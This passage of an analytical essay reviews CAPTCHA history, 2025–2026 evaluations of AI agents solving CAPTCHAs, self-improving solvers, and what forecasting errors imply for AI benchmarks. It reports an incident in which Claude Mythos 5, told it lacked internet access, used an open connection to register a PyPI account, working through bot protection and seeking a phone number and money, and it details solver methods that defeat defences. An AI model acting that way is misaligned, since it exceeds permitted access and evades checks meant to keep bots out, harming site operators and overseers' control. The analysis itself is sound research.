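| HLL, plain pages (Song and colleagues) | June 2026 | 10 | Claude Opus 4.6, 90.0% | Qwen-Max, 9.4% |

The averages in HLL hide large differences between puzzles. The next table gives pass rates on uncluttered pages for four of the eight models.

| Puzzle | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
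|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type out text | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Align a slider | 98.3% | 92.3% | 68.5% | 48.3% |
| Fit a jigsaw piece | 97.8% | 76.5% | 96.3% | 36.5% |
| Choose the missing patch | 98.3% | 73.3% | 96.8% | 15.3% |
| Select a category of image | 98.0% | 72.8% | 98.0% | 62.8% |
| Logic and arithmetic | 96.3% | 67.5% | 73.8% | 17.5% |
| Click images in order | 96.5% | 85.8% | 43.5% | 23.8% |
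| Click icons in order | 55.5% | 28.3% | 25.3% | 22.3% |
| Restore scrambled tiles | 96.5% | 53.8% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Rearrange a board | 63.0% | 88.0% | 61.5% | 27.8% |

All four models read the text perfectly, although nobody had built them to do so. On eight of the ten types, Opus 4.6 scored above the 93.3 percent that people scored in Open CaptchaWorld, but the puzzles were different, so this doesn't establish that the model matched people. Even on its worst type, the model would need fewer than two attempts on average to pass.

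Song and colleagues conclude that current agents are still brittle. Their case rests partly on the spread between models and partly on harder conditions. They added irrelevant or deceptive content to the pages, made some puzzles more difficult, and in some trials required evidence of how the agent had reached its answer. In those trials a run counts as a success only if

1[ŷ = y] × V = 1,

where ŷ is the submitted answer, y is the right one, 1[ŷ = y] equals 1 if they match and 0 otherwise, and V is 1 if the recorded clicks and drags fit the way the puzzle is meant to be solved. An agent that finds the right answer but submits it without a plausible series of actions therefore fails. Pass rates fell on cluttered pages and fell further under this rule. This is closer to how operators protect real sites, although HLL doesn't reproduce a full commercial system for detecting bots.

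By the 1 percent standard, all nine agents tested in May 2025 broke Open CaptchaWorld as a whole on the day it was released, but none came close to human performance.

### No forecasts, and scores that don't line up

None of the three groups seems to have predicted how long its puzzles would stay hard. "Humanity's Last Line" suggests finality but gives no date. Luo and colleagues planned to keep adding puzzles, which is sensible but makes scores harder to compare over time. Like the 2003 definition, their description of the puzzles as easy for people and hard for models refers only to the present.

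The results rose from 40 percent in May 2025 to 90 percent in June 2026, but they came from different puzzles. CaptchaBench, which tested six general models on the same puzzles, shows no such rise. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, solved 43.9 percent. Gemini 3 Pro, released that November and far stronger on most other tasks, solved 45.8 percent. GPT-5, released between the two, did worst of the six, 13 points below the older o3. Either general models made no progress on such puzzles for nine months and then a great deal in the next few months, or the scores partly reflect something other than ability.

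Papers also keep citing old scores. In May 2026, Wang, Liu and colleagues still cited Open CaptchaWorld's year-old figure of about 40 percent as the best that agents could do, although Opus 4.6 was already available. The HLL scores are also out of date, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all since released stronger models. By late 2026, the best agents could probably solve more than 90 percent of those puzzles, although GPT-5's result shows that a newer model doesn't always score higher.

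### A solver that learns from its failures

Luo and colleagues noticed that agents, unlike people, don't learn from puzzles they have already solved. A model starts each session with no memory of the last one, so its hundredth slider puzzle takes as long and costs as much as its first.

Salman and Bicakci removed this disadvantage in September 2026 with a solver for the picture grids of reCAPTCHA's second version. It combines the detector from Plesner's team with a small open vision-language model. The detector takes about 4 milliseconds per picture and the vision-language model about 225, so the detector runs first and passes on only the pictures it classifies with low confidence, about 30 percent of challenges. The vision-language model's answers then become training examples for the detector. The detector learned to recognise new kinds of object without human labelling, usually after one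 or two encounters.

The combined solver was right 85.4 percent of the time across 16 kinds of picture, better than either part alone. This figure appears to describe single pictures, so it can't be compared with the pass rates for whole puzzles. If a grid required nine correct answers and the errors were independent, that accuracy would give a pass rate of about 24 percent, or 61 percent with one mistake allowed. The real rate should be higher because errors are unlikely to be independent when each challenge asks about only one kind of object, as hCaptcha's grids do.

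Salman and Bicakci also tested a defence against the detector. An operator who has a copy of the detector can alter pictures slightly so that it misreads them, and such alterations cut its accuracy from 83 percent to zero. The vision-language model still got 75 percent of the altered pictures right. After training on that model's labels, the detector recovered to 65 percent, compared with 71 percent after training on perfect labels. Salman and Bicakci then simulated a year in which the operator made new alterations every month, and the solver recovered each time. Over the year, labels that were only about 70 percent accurate worked as well as perfect ones. Salman and Bicakci attribute this to the errors in the labels, which made the retrained detector harder for the operator to copy.

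Changing the pictures, as Google did after 2016, therefore delays solvers for less time than it used to. If a solver can catch up by itself after a few failures, a low pass rate on the first day is weak evidence that the rate will still be low a week later.

### Claude Mythos 5 at a registration page

The best-known failure of 2026 involved Claude Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking skills. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a security exercise in which the company told the model that it had no internet access, although a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The model tried to open an account at PyPI, the public index of software for the programming language Python, whose registration page has protection against bots.

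Most of what is known about the puzzles comes from press accounts of the transcript, which Anthropic published. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that the CAPTCHA stumped the model. A Ukrainian news report, *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic* ("Anthropic's dangerous mistake"; InternetUA, 2026), gives more detail. The model read a picture of distorted text correctly. It then met hCaptcha puzzles that required picking the odd one out among several animals, and it spent a long time comparing two nearly identical crocodiles, comparing frogs, and looking for the outline of a cat among gorillas. Even after it had learned to solve these, the site kept rejecting its answers because its reasoning took more than two minutes, and by then the challenge had expired. It got through once it decided faster.

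"Stumped" is therefore accurate for much of the run but not for its end. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) confirms that the model registered an account and gives other reasons for the delay. The model spent more than 200 actions looking for an email provider that PyPI would accept, and about 260 more looking for a phone number and, briefly, for money to pay for one. InternetUA says the puzzles took up hundreds of the transcript's 1,022 pages, but pages of reasoning are a poor measure of difficulty for a model that writes so much.

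This was a single run not designed to measure CAPTCHA-solving, so it yields no pass rate. It does show how uneven one model's skills can be. The same run included attacks on real computer systems, yet a puzzle made for ordinary visitors delayed the model for longer than many security experts would have guessed. Anyone who had seen only the repeated rejections in the server's records would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't tell the animals apart.

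### Why the models fail

For forecasters, the cause of a failure matters more than the failure itself. A model that can't identify which animal is different lacks the capability, but if it identifies the animal and answers too late, a better set-up would reveal the capability. Researchers call this second problem one of elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do.

Refusals probably don't explain the low scores. Companies train their models to decline some harmful requests, and a success rate counts a refusal as a failure, but a model that refused to solve CAPTCHAs would presumably refuse every kind. Instead, scores varied widely by type of puzzle. Claude Sonnet 4.6 typed out every text in HLL but restored none of the scrambled tiles, and GPT-5 passed 67 percent of CaptchaBench's icon-clicking puzzles but 3.5 percent of those that involved matching a rotation.

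Refusal doesn't explain Mythos 5's difficulties either. Anthropic ran it without the filters that protect its public products, but the model had still been through safety training. When Anthropic later replayed the run and questioned the model at the point where it first detected the bot protection, it replied that it would abort if it met genuine-looking identity verification. But in the original run, it kept working on the animals. When refusals lower a score, the score isn't evidence about ability.

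Luo and colleagues put more weight on overthinking. They asked people and models to count the steps that a puzzle requires. For a puzzle in which the visitor clicks icons in a given order, a person counted three steps and o3 counted five, because it also counted memorising the order and checking the screen after each click. This shows that models describe the task in finer detail, but it doesn't show that the extra detail makes them fail. If long reasoning were the main problem, o3 should have done badly in the same evaluation. It was the best of the nine agents, while o1, which also reasons at length before answering, was among the worst.

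Overthinking does more obvious harm when there is a time limit, as it did with Mythos 5. The model's late answers were failures of elicitation, since it could solve the puzzles and passed when it answered faster. That may not matter to the operator, because the test kept the model out for as long as it was slow. But relying on such a test means forecasting that models will stay slow, which is probably riskier than a forecast about their vision. The small model in Salman and Bicakci's solver needs about two seconds for a grid of nine pictures. Searles's participants took 15 to 32 seconds over image grids in 2023, so a time limit that stopped this solver would also stop nearly all human users.

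A model can also fail a puzzle because of the interface between them. Of the six general models tested on CaptchaBench, Gemini 3 Pro was the best at counting darts, matching rotations and connecting icons. In all three tasks, the solver flips through candidate pictures and stops at the right one. Yet it passed none of the 200 puzzles that required clicking icons in order, and only 3 percent of those that required dragging a piece into place. Both tasks depend on exact screen positions. Since the model could see well enough to lead on the other three tasks, its zero probably came from how it reported positions. Every model received the same standard prompt, whether or not it suited that model. Gemini 3 Pro's successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, aligned 92 percent of the sliders in HLL. The puzzles were different, but better vision would hardly explain a rise from 3 to 92 percent between neighbouring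 versions.

GPT-4o passed about 6 percent of the puzzles in Open CaptchaWorld as a plain browser agent. It passed 60.7 percent of a different and probably easier collection as the model inside Halligan, which turns each challenge into a search through possible actions. Some of that gap comes from the difference in puzzles, but Halligan also beat every plain general model on CaptchaBench, where all of them faced the same puzzles. A general model's low score with a generic prompt is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve with it. Distractions such as advertising banners and image noise cut Halligan's pass rates by 15 to 50 percent.

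There is good evidence for weak perception, the explanation that would mean the models really lacked the capability. Wang, Liu and colleagues had their own solver box the parts of a picture it considered relevant before acting. It passed 16 percent of the time when it found fewer than 20 percent of the parts that mattered, and 91 percent of the time when it found more than 60 percent. The difference may be partly because some puzzles are harder in every respect, but it fits the mistakes of the general models, which tended to judge a picture by its overall impression and miss details.

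The researchers acted on this during training. Their model first learned to imitate worked solutions, which brought its average pass rate to 68.1 percent but left it below 50 percent on two tasks. It then practised by trial and error, with rewards for solving puzzles and making valid moves. On the two weak tasks, it was also rewarded for drawing its boxes in the right places. Its pass rate rose from 49 to 71 percent on connecting icons and from 14 to 71 percent on selecting images. The practice and the other rewards must account for some of the improvement, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of looking in the right place.

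Before this training, the 7-billion-parameter model could not solve the puzzles in practice, and much larger models scored below 50 percent on them. The team then closed most of the gap with a program that generates puzzles and 16 graphics processors of a type sold since 2020. Even when a model fails because it can't see well enough, adding the missing skill may take few resources, and a forecaster who looked only at the scores of general models would have had no sign of that.

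## How accurate the forecasts were, and in which direction they erred

CAPTCHA designers and the experts they consulted seem to have made only two forecasts that included a number or a date, and both underestimated what programs could do. Microsoft's researchers gave a number for Asirra, their test with photographs of cats and dogs. In 2012, Luis von Ahn said that people could probably beat the machines for another ten years.

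The table lists the forecasts alongside vaguer statements and tests for which no forecast is known. A test's first public break is the first published program that passed it at least 1 percent of the time. When only the year of an event is known, the lag is calculated as if it happened in July.

| Test | Forecast | Number or date? | Deployed | First public break | Lag in years | Retired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
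| AltaVista's letters | Sufficient "at this time" | Neither | 1997 | None known | – | Not known |
| EZ-Gimpy (Yahoo) | None for this test; its designers' general aim was "many years" | Neither | September 2001 | September 2002 | 1.0 | By August 2004 |
| Pessimal print | Will defy attack "for many years" | Neither | Never | None known | – | – |
| Hotmail's letters and arcs | "Extremely difficult and expensive" for computers | Neither | About 2002 | April 2008 | 5.8 | Not known |
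| Yahoo, second version | None stated | – | August 2004 | Late 2004 | 0.3 | By March 2008 |
| Asirra | Programs pass at most once in 54,000 tries, barring a major advance | Number | March 2007 | March 2008 | 1.0 | Not known |
| reCAPTCHA's distorted words | None stated at launch; in 2012, people stay ahead for ten more years | Date | May 2007 | December 2009 | 2.6 | March 2018 |
| reCAPTCHA's image grids | Harder for programs than text | Neither | December 2014 | 2016 | 1.6 | Still in use |
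| hCaptcha's image grids | None stated | – | By April 2020 | 2021 | At least 1.2 | Not known |
| Puzzle collections of 2025 and 2026 | None stated | – | Never | On release | – | – |

Some of these dates are approximate. Hotmail's date comes from Neowin's *Stopping Spam with Kittens* (2007), in which Kevin Larson of Microsoft says the company had been using distorted letters for about five years. hCaptcha's lag is a minimum because the service existed before Cloudflare adopted it in April 2020. Asirra's end is harder to date. A contributor to W3C's *web-security technologies, CAPTCHA, v1*, an email discussion at the web's main standards body, still linked to it in September 2014 but called it an older project.

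### How long the tests lasted

Seven of the tests have both a deployment date and a first public break. The average time between the two was about 1.9 years (13.5 years / 7).

To see how uncertain that figure is, suppose every test has the same constant chance of breaking in any given year. If *r* tests break over a total of *T* years at risk, the 95 percent interval for the mean time to a break runs from 2*T*/χ²(0.975) to 2*T*/χ²(0.025), where χ²(*q*) is the value that a chi-squared variable with 2*r* degrees of freedom stays below with probability *q*. Five breaks in 13 years give a mean of 2.6 years, and the chi-squared values of 20.5 and 3.25 give an interval from 1.3 to 8.0 years. For the seven breaks in the table, the chi-squared values are 26.1 and 5.63, and the interval runs from 1.0 to 4.8 years.

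| Cases included | Breaks | Years at risk | Mean years to a break | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven tests | 7 | 13.5 | 1.9 | 1.0 to 4.8 |
| Without Hotmail | 6 | 7.8 | 1.3 | 0.7 to 3.5 |
| All seven, if a break requires a 40% pass rate | 7 | 20.4 | 2.9 | 1.6 to 7.3 |
| All seven, plus AltaVista's test if it ran unbroken for five years | 7 | 18.5 | 2.6 | 1.4 to 6.6 |

This settles very little, because about 7 percent of tests survive for five years if the true mean is 1.9 years, and about 35 percent do if it is 4.8 years. A designer would be foolish to promise "many years" in the first case, but the promise would come true fairly often in the second. Hotmail's test alone accounts for over two fifths of the years at risk, so a different launch date for that test would shift the estimate.

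The time between a CAPTCHA's release and its defeat shows no clear trend. EZ-Gimpy lasted a year in 2001, and reCAPTCHA's grids lasted 1.6 years from 2014, although machine vision had improved greatly in between. One reason is that designers kept moving to tasks that were harder for programs. Another is that the date of a break depends on when somebody tries. Philippe Golle beat Asirra with methods that were already standard when Microsoft launched it, so the year's delay was mostly the time a capable researcher took to become interested, do the work and write it up.

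The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful because researchers' attention comes in bursts and the same few teams are responsible for several of the breaks. Some tests also fail too early to have a lag. In July 2026 Google was trying out a version of reCAPTCHA that uses a webcam to map 21 points on a visitor's hand. *Google testing controversial webcam-based reCAPTCHA that asks for a hand scan* (James, 2026) reports that testers beat it with a stock photo.

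### Claims that a task would stay hard

The forecast for Asirra was wrong by the widest margin. Golle's program would have succeeded roughly 2,000 times as often as Elson and colleagues expected, even with the token bucket that their figure of one in 54,000 seems to assume. Von Ahn's ten-year forecast failed in less than two years, when Google's researchers published their Street View network in December 2013.

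The claims without numbers are harder to score. "Many years" was wrong for EZ-Gimpy by any reasonable reading. "Extremely difficult and expensive" was wrong about Hotmail's test by April 2008 at the latest, but by then the test had gone more than five years without a published attack, which a designer might call a success.

People also kept repeating such claims after they stopped being true, as Yu and Yan did about cats and dogs in 2009 and CaptchaMind's developers did about agents in 2026.

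Jitendra Malik avoided this error and was right that he could defeat EZ-Gimpy. But he was about to work on the problem himself, while the experts polled about Asirra apparently were not.

### Claims that CAPTCHAs were about to disappear

Other forecasters erred in the opposite direction. In 2012, the year of von Ahn's ten-year forecast, a rival prediction was that CAPTCHAs would soon be meaningless. Burgess wrote in *CAPTCHA Is Dying* (2017) that the test was on its way out and described how companies were reinventing it. In 2019 Aaron Malenfant, the technical lead of Google's reCAPTCHA team, told The Verge that the technology would not last, according to Belshaw in *CAPTCHA is an arms race we're losing against AI bots*. Jason Polakis, one of the researchers who had broken the image grids, was more guarded that year. He said that an alternative was needed but that "there's not a concrete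 plan yet" (Christian, *CAPTCHAs Are Getting Harder Because AI Is Getting Smarter*).

Some companies acted on the expectation. Cloudflare announced in April 2022 that it would stop using CAPTCHAs. Five months later it introduced Turnstile, which checks the visitor's browser instead of setting a puzzle. Predictions of the CAPTCHA's end have continued. Gupta, in *The CAPTCHA*, a mock death certificate, lists the test as "still dying" and projects its end for 2027. Harper wrote in *AI Is Killing the CAPTCHA* (November 2026) that robots may finally kill it.

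Websites have kept installing the services that supply these tests. HTTP Archive, which surveys millions of sites every year, found bot protection on 31.1 percent of mobile sites in 2025, up from 26.5 percent the year before. reCAPTCHA was the most common service. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) looked for four services on the landing pages of 350,174 popular sites and found at least one on 35,786 of them, or about 10 percent. WMTips' *Captcha Services* (2026) and Zyte, a company that sells web-scraping tools, report figures between these two.

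| Survey | What it counted | Share of sites | reCAPTCHA's share of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP Archive | Bot protection of any kind, mobile sites | 31.1% | Largest service |
| Zyte | CAPTCHA services | 22.5% | 49.4% |
| WMTips | CAPTCHA services | 14.6% | 67.5% |
| Ousat and colleagues | Four services, landing pages only | 10.2% | About 92% |

The surveys differ because they count different things. HTTP Archive includes products that never show a puzzle, while Ousat and colleagues missed every site that has a test on its registration page but not on its landing page. Estimates of how many sites use reCAPTCHA differ just as much, from 3.6 million live sites in TechnologyChecker's *CAPTCHA & Bot Detection Services Market Share & Usage Statistics* (2026) to 10.2 million in *CAPTURE* (2025). All of these figures suggest that CAPTCHAs did not become meaningless in 2012.

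Forecasts that CAPTCHAs would disappear were more accurate if they referred to puzzles. Of the sites on which Ousat and colleagues found a CAPTCHA service, 67 percent used reCAPTCHA version 3, which scores visitors in the background and shows them nothing to solve. Version 2, which uses a tick-box and image grids, was on 25 percent, and hCaptcha was on 3 percent. Version 2 and hCaptcha together were on about 3 percent of all the landing pages, and many of their visitors see no puzzle either. A 2017 prediction that most sites would stop relying mainly on puzzles was therefore roughly right, but a prediction that sites would abandon CAPTCHA services was wrong. It was seldom clear from the headlines which was meant, and Gupta's forecast for 2027 is ambiguous in the same way. A usable version would be that, by the end of 2027, version 2 and hCaptcha will be on fewer than 1 percent of the landing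 pages in a repeat of the same crawl.

Many people expected the end of CAPTCHAs too early, apparently because they assumed that operators would withdraw a test once programs could pass it. But a test can be worth keeping long after that, because a site that faces only crude bots benefits from any test those bots fail. Rijo calls the premise of CAPTCHAs economic rather than cryptographic, because the aim was to set a task that takes a person little effort and a program a lot. Ting Wang, a security researcher at Penn State, says in Thompson's *AI Bots May Have Defeated CAPTCHA Tests for Good* that CAPTCHAs still stop "low-profile bots" but not sophisticated ones, and that the owners of simple bots may give up after a couple of failures.

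Zyte's data fit this explanation. CAPTCHAs appeared on 33 percent of sites with fewer than 350,000 monthly visits but on only 23 percent of those with more than 21.5 million. A small site can install a CAPTCHA cheaply and has no security team to run anything better. Banks, which lose more when a bot gets in, use CAPTCHAs on only 10 percent of their sites. Zyte suggests that banks have replaced visible tests with invisible checks.

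The most cautious of these forecasts may prove the most accurate. Cengiz Acartürk, a cognitive scientist at Jagiellonian University in Kraków, told Thompson that CAPTCHAs might become obsolete in the next couple of decades. He added that they could survive, since people were still using passwords 20 years after Bill Gates predicted their end.

The forecasts erred in two directions because they were about different things. The designers underestimated what programs would be able to do. The people who announced the end of CAPTCHAs were mostly right about what programs could do, or soon would be able to do, but they wrongly expected website operators to stop using CAPTCHAs as a result.

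### Do experts underestimate progress?

The simplest explanation for the designers' errors is that experts expect AI to improve more slowly than it does. Von Ahn's forecast best supports this explanation. He knew the technology as well as anyone and gave a date, but he was wrong by a factor of more than five. The cause was a general advance in neural networks that was already under way when he spoke. Henry Baird's forecast for pessimal print, which extrapolated from slow progress in commercial OCR, also fits. Yan and El Ahmad's forecast fits too, since they doubted in 2008 that any single attack would work on all text CAPTCHAs, and the general solver of 2014 largely disproved this.

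Asirra is a poor example of a mistaken forecast because the experts misjudged what machine vision could already do in 2007, not how fast it would improve. They thought that beating 60 percent accuracy would take a major advance, but Golle did it without one. A forecaster who shared their view of 2007 would have made the same error even after predicting the next ten years of progress perfectly.

Malik's forecast and Manuel Blum's expectation that AI would eventually solve every such problem both count against this explanation. The forecasts also came disproportionately from people who had built a test and wanted others to use it, so their optimism may be better evidence about product design than about experts in general. Some people expected too much of AI, including Dileep George of Vicarious, who in 2013 called CAPTCHAs a stepping stone to a general algorithm for vision.

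There are too few wrong forecasts to establish whether forecasters tend to underestimate AI. If forecasters had no bias and each wrong forecast was equally likely to be too high or too low, two wrong forecasts would both underestimate AI a quarter of the time. Counting Yan and El Ahmad's doubt as a third lowers that to an eighth, which is still weak evidence of a general tendency.

### Do experts overlook shortcuts?

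Perhaps the experts judged the general problem well but didn't notice that a test posed a much easier one. Recognising a cat in any position was hard in 2007, but Golle's program didn't need to find the cat. Similarly, separating touching characters remained hard after Yan and El Ahmad broke Hotmail's test, in which the thick arcs didn't touch the letters.

The seven first breaks mostly fit this account:

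| Test | What the first break relied on | General advance or shortcut? |
|---|---|---|
| EZ-Gimpy | A method for recognising objects of all kinds, plus a short dictionary | Mostly general |
| Yahoo, second version | Rules for locating characters, written for this test | Shortcut |
| Hotmail | Differences between arcs and letters | Shortcut |
| Asirra | Colours and textures | Shortcut |
| reCAPTCHA's words | A program that worked on one version | Shortcut |
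| reCAPTCHA's grids | Commercial image-describing services, lenient grading and repeated pictures | Both |
| hCaptcha's grids | A standard network retrained on nine kinds of object | Mostly shortcut |

Shortcuts remain useful even when general models are available. *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a solver in which a script found the correct answer in 0.006 seconds, but the model rejected it and lost 20 points. Weaker models followed their instructions and avoided the mistake.

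Von Ahn's forecast is the best evidence against this account, because Google's researchers refuted it without a shortcut, using a network they had designed to read house numbers. The general models that solved every text puzzle in HLL, the June 2026 evaluation, also needed no shortcut.

The claim that experts judge the general problem well is also hard to refute if nobody predicts when that problem will be solved. The experts polled about Asirra made an exception for a major advance, and deep learning provided one within seven years. Nobody knows whether that was sooner or later than they expected.

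The two explanations fit different events. A program can pass 1 percent of challenges by exploiting a single weakness, so the first break usually comes from a shortcut. To match people on every picture, a program has to do most of what people do, which has usually required a general advance. Both happened with Asirra, where Golle's 2008 attack used a shortcut and the 2014 deep-learning program relied on a general advance. An expert asked about a test therefore needs to estimate separately when someone will find a weakness and when programs will do the task as well as people.

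### Did attackers choose the easy targets?

The history of CAPTCHAs may also be weak evidence about AI, because it consists largely of successful attacks. Researchers who want a publication pick tests that look breakable, and they often have nothing to publish if the attack fails. Elie Bursztein's team reported in 2011 that it had failed to break reCAPTCHA, but the same paper described successful attacks on many other schemes. Nobody seems to have published an attack on AltaVista's test or on pessimal print, and it is impossible to tell whether anyone tried.

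Criminals are even more selective. Ousat and colleagues note that most malicious actors care about cost and tend to choose the cheapest method. They list seven solving services that charge from $0.10 to $5.00 per 1,000 answers. In their trials, the services got past every test that set a challenge, but succeeded only 23 percent of the time on average against reCAPTCHA version 3, which sets none. An attacker with access to such a service has no reason to develop better machine vision.

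This kind of selection could distort the estimated time to a break more than the small number of cases does. Suppose that, in addition to the seven known breaks, researchers had tried and failed to break seven other tests, each in use for three years, and had not published the failures. The total time at risk would rise from 13.5 to 34.5 years, and the mean time to a break from 1.9 to 4.9 years. That is just outside the 95 percent interval, which allows for chance but not for missing cases. Secret breaks by spammers would lower the mean, because they happen before the published breaks or are never published.

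News coverage is selective in a different way, because surprising successes and surprising failures both make good stories. On 9 September 2026, 爱范儿's *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码，最聪明的AI，遇上最笨的人类* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 had passed all 48 levels of a browser game that parodies CAPTCHAs. The levels include finding Waldo on a wall of graffiti, drawing a perfect circle and parking a car. Nine days later, Schneier's *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (2026) highlighted the transcript in which Anthropic's model went back and forth over an odd-one-out puzzle until the challenge expired. A reader who saw only one of these stories would badly misjudge what the leading models could do, and neither story includes a pass rate over many attempts.

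The idea that attackers chose weak targets fits some of the cases poorly. The Yahoo, Hotmail and reCAPTCHA tests were among the most prominent of their time, and researchers attacked them because so many people used them. The 2014 solver's developers ran it on eight widely used schemes and reported all the results, including a pass rate of only 5 percent on Yahoo's. Most of the scores published in the 2025 and 2026 evaluations were low.

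Selection also doesn't change whether a forecast was wrong. One working program refutes a designer's claim that no program can pass a test, however many others failed. If 50 teams had tried to classify Asirra's photographs and only Golle had succeeded, the forecast of 60 percent would have been just as wrong. Selection matters when someone uses the published breaks to estimate how long an average test lasts or how quickly AI in general is improving.

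Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by choosing tests at random, paying several teams to attack each one for a fixed time, and publishing every result. If the teams failed to break most of the tests, the published record would have been misleading. If they broke most of them with methods that worked on nothing else, experts would have reason to look harder for shortcuts. If a single general model passed nearly all of them well before the experts' median date, that would be much better evidence that experts underestimated progress than two forecasts can provide.

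## What the record implies for AI benchmarks

Like CAPTCHA designers, many designers of AI benchmarks look for tasks that people can do and current models can't, so they face the same forecasting problem. In 2026, one benchmark lasted less than six months even though the best models had initially scored less than 1 percent on it, a score that makes a benchmark look as though it will last for years.

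### Keeping the tasks that models fail

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of the same name, with 2,500 academic questions in over a hundred subjects. Contributors first tested each draft question on several leading models, and it could go forward only if the models failed. On multiple-choice questions, the models had to do worse on average than random guessing. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went forward. Human reviewers then narrowed these down to the final set.

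Phan and colleagues tested eight models on the finished exam and reported scores from 2.7 percent (GPT-4o) to 13.4 percent (o3-mini). They acknowledge that such low scores are "partially by design".

An invented example shows how low a score this kind of selection can produce. Suppose a model is given 1,000 draft questions. It gets 800 of them right 90 percent of the time and the other 200 right 10 percent of the time, for an average of 74 percent. The organisers keep only the questions it gets wrong five times in a row. An easy question is kept with probability 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, and a hard one with probability 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. About 118 questions remain, nearly all of them hard, and the model scores about 10 percent on them. If 990 of the drafts had been easy, only about six questions would have remained, but the model would still have scored about 10 percent, because the score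 leaves out the discarded questions, which it could usually answer.

A low score is also weak evidence of how far off success is, because a nearly correct answer and a completely wrong one both count as zero. On a task with several steps, the accuracies multiply, as they do for the characters of a CAPTCHA, so a modest improvement at each step can turn many near misses into passes.

A benchmark's useful life is often short because its questions must be too hard for current models but still within what experts can write and verify. If that range is narrow, models may cover it in a year of fast progress.

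Some benchmarks have low first scores without using this kind of filter. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 real projects, mostly from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. Some projects were excluded for practical reasons, such as needing physical labour or involving files that evaluators couldn't open. Human evaluators compared each AI agent's work with the professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. That score is better evidence of difficulty than a low score on questions chosen because models had failed them.

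Scores still rose quickly. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent, about a year after the benchmark came out. Choosing tasks that current models fail can explain why scores start low, but the rise on this index suggests that rapid progress can shorten a benchmark's useful life even without such selection.

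### What the designers expected

Phan and colleagues wrote that models could plausibly exceed 50 percent on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025. No forecast about CAPTCHAs had given both a performance level and a date. But "plausibly" could mean a 10 percent chance or a 60 percent chance, and they didn't specify whether a model was allowed to search the web or use other tools.

*ReThinker* (February 2026) reported that xAI's Grok 4 scored about 25.4 percent on the exam's text-only questions, about half the forecast level. If that score was typical of the best models of 2025, Phan and colleagues overestimated the pace of progress, the opposite of the CAPTCHA designers' error. But one model's score can't settle a forecast about the best models, and the leaders have changed since. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the top score without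 tools when the model came out in June 2026.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the ARC-AGI series of benchmarks in 2019. The foundation that now runs it aims for tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). In the first two versions, the test-taker sees pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one into the other. The third, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the goal as well as the rules.

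The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the foundation tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two finished every level. The foundation also aimed to stop a program that moved at random from winning a level more than once in 10,000 tries, the same limit that Microsoft's researchers set for CAPTCHAs in 2005.

Before the release, the foundation expected that an AI that managed to solve a game would still need many more moves than a person. The scoring puts a heavy penalty on such waste. If a typical successful person finishes a level in *h* moves and the AI takes *a*, the score for the level is

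S = (min(1.15, h/a))².

On ARC-AGI-3, an AI that takes twice as many moves as the person it is compared with scores 25 percent. Later levels count for more, and a model must stop once it exceeds five times that person's number of moves. When the benchmark was released, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

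On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 under standard conditions and 99.9 percent with software that kept its reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that with this software, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize acknowledges that its expectation about wasted moves now holds only for brute-force methods. Leading models tend either not to understand a game at all or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as people. That pattern helps explain why the near-zero scores in spring were such a poor guide to the September results.

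The test conditions accounted for part of the low scores. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed a threefold rise for GPT-5.6 to letting the model retain its reasoning and condense a long history. Earlier, the foundation had found that Opus 4.6 scored zero on one game by itself and 97.1 percent with software that researchers had written for such games. On another game, the model scored zero with or without the same software. Nobody could have told from the model's scores without the software which game it could play well with it.

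| Benchmark | Released | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | GPT-4o, 5% (2024) | o3, 75.7% (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | o3, 3.0% (May 2025) | Contest winner, 91.25% (December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard conditions | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, 0.5% (March 2026) | Claude Fable 5.2, 81.2% (December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, with the developer's own software | March 2026 | – | GPT-6.2 Astra, 100% (December 2026) |
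| Remote Labor Index | October 2025 | Best agent, 2.5% (October 2025) | Claude Fable 5.2, 41.3% (November 2026) |

The December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The contest winner's system ran offline, so high scores on the second version no longer depend on access to a leading company's model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another offline system, built on a freely available model, that scored 87 percent on the second version's public leaderboard and 76 percent on the third's. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027.

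### Forecasting in log-odds

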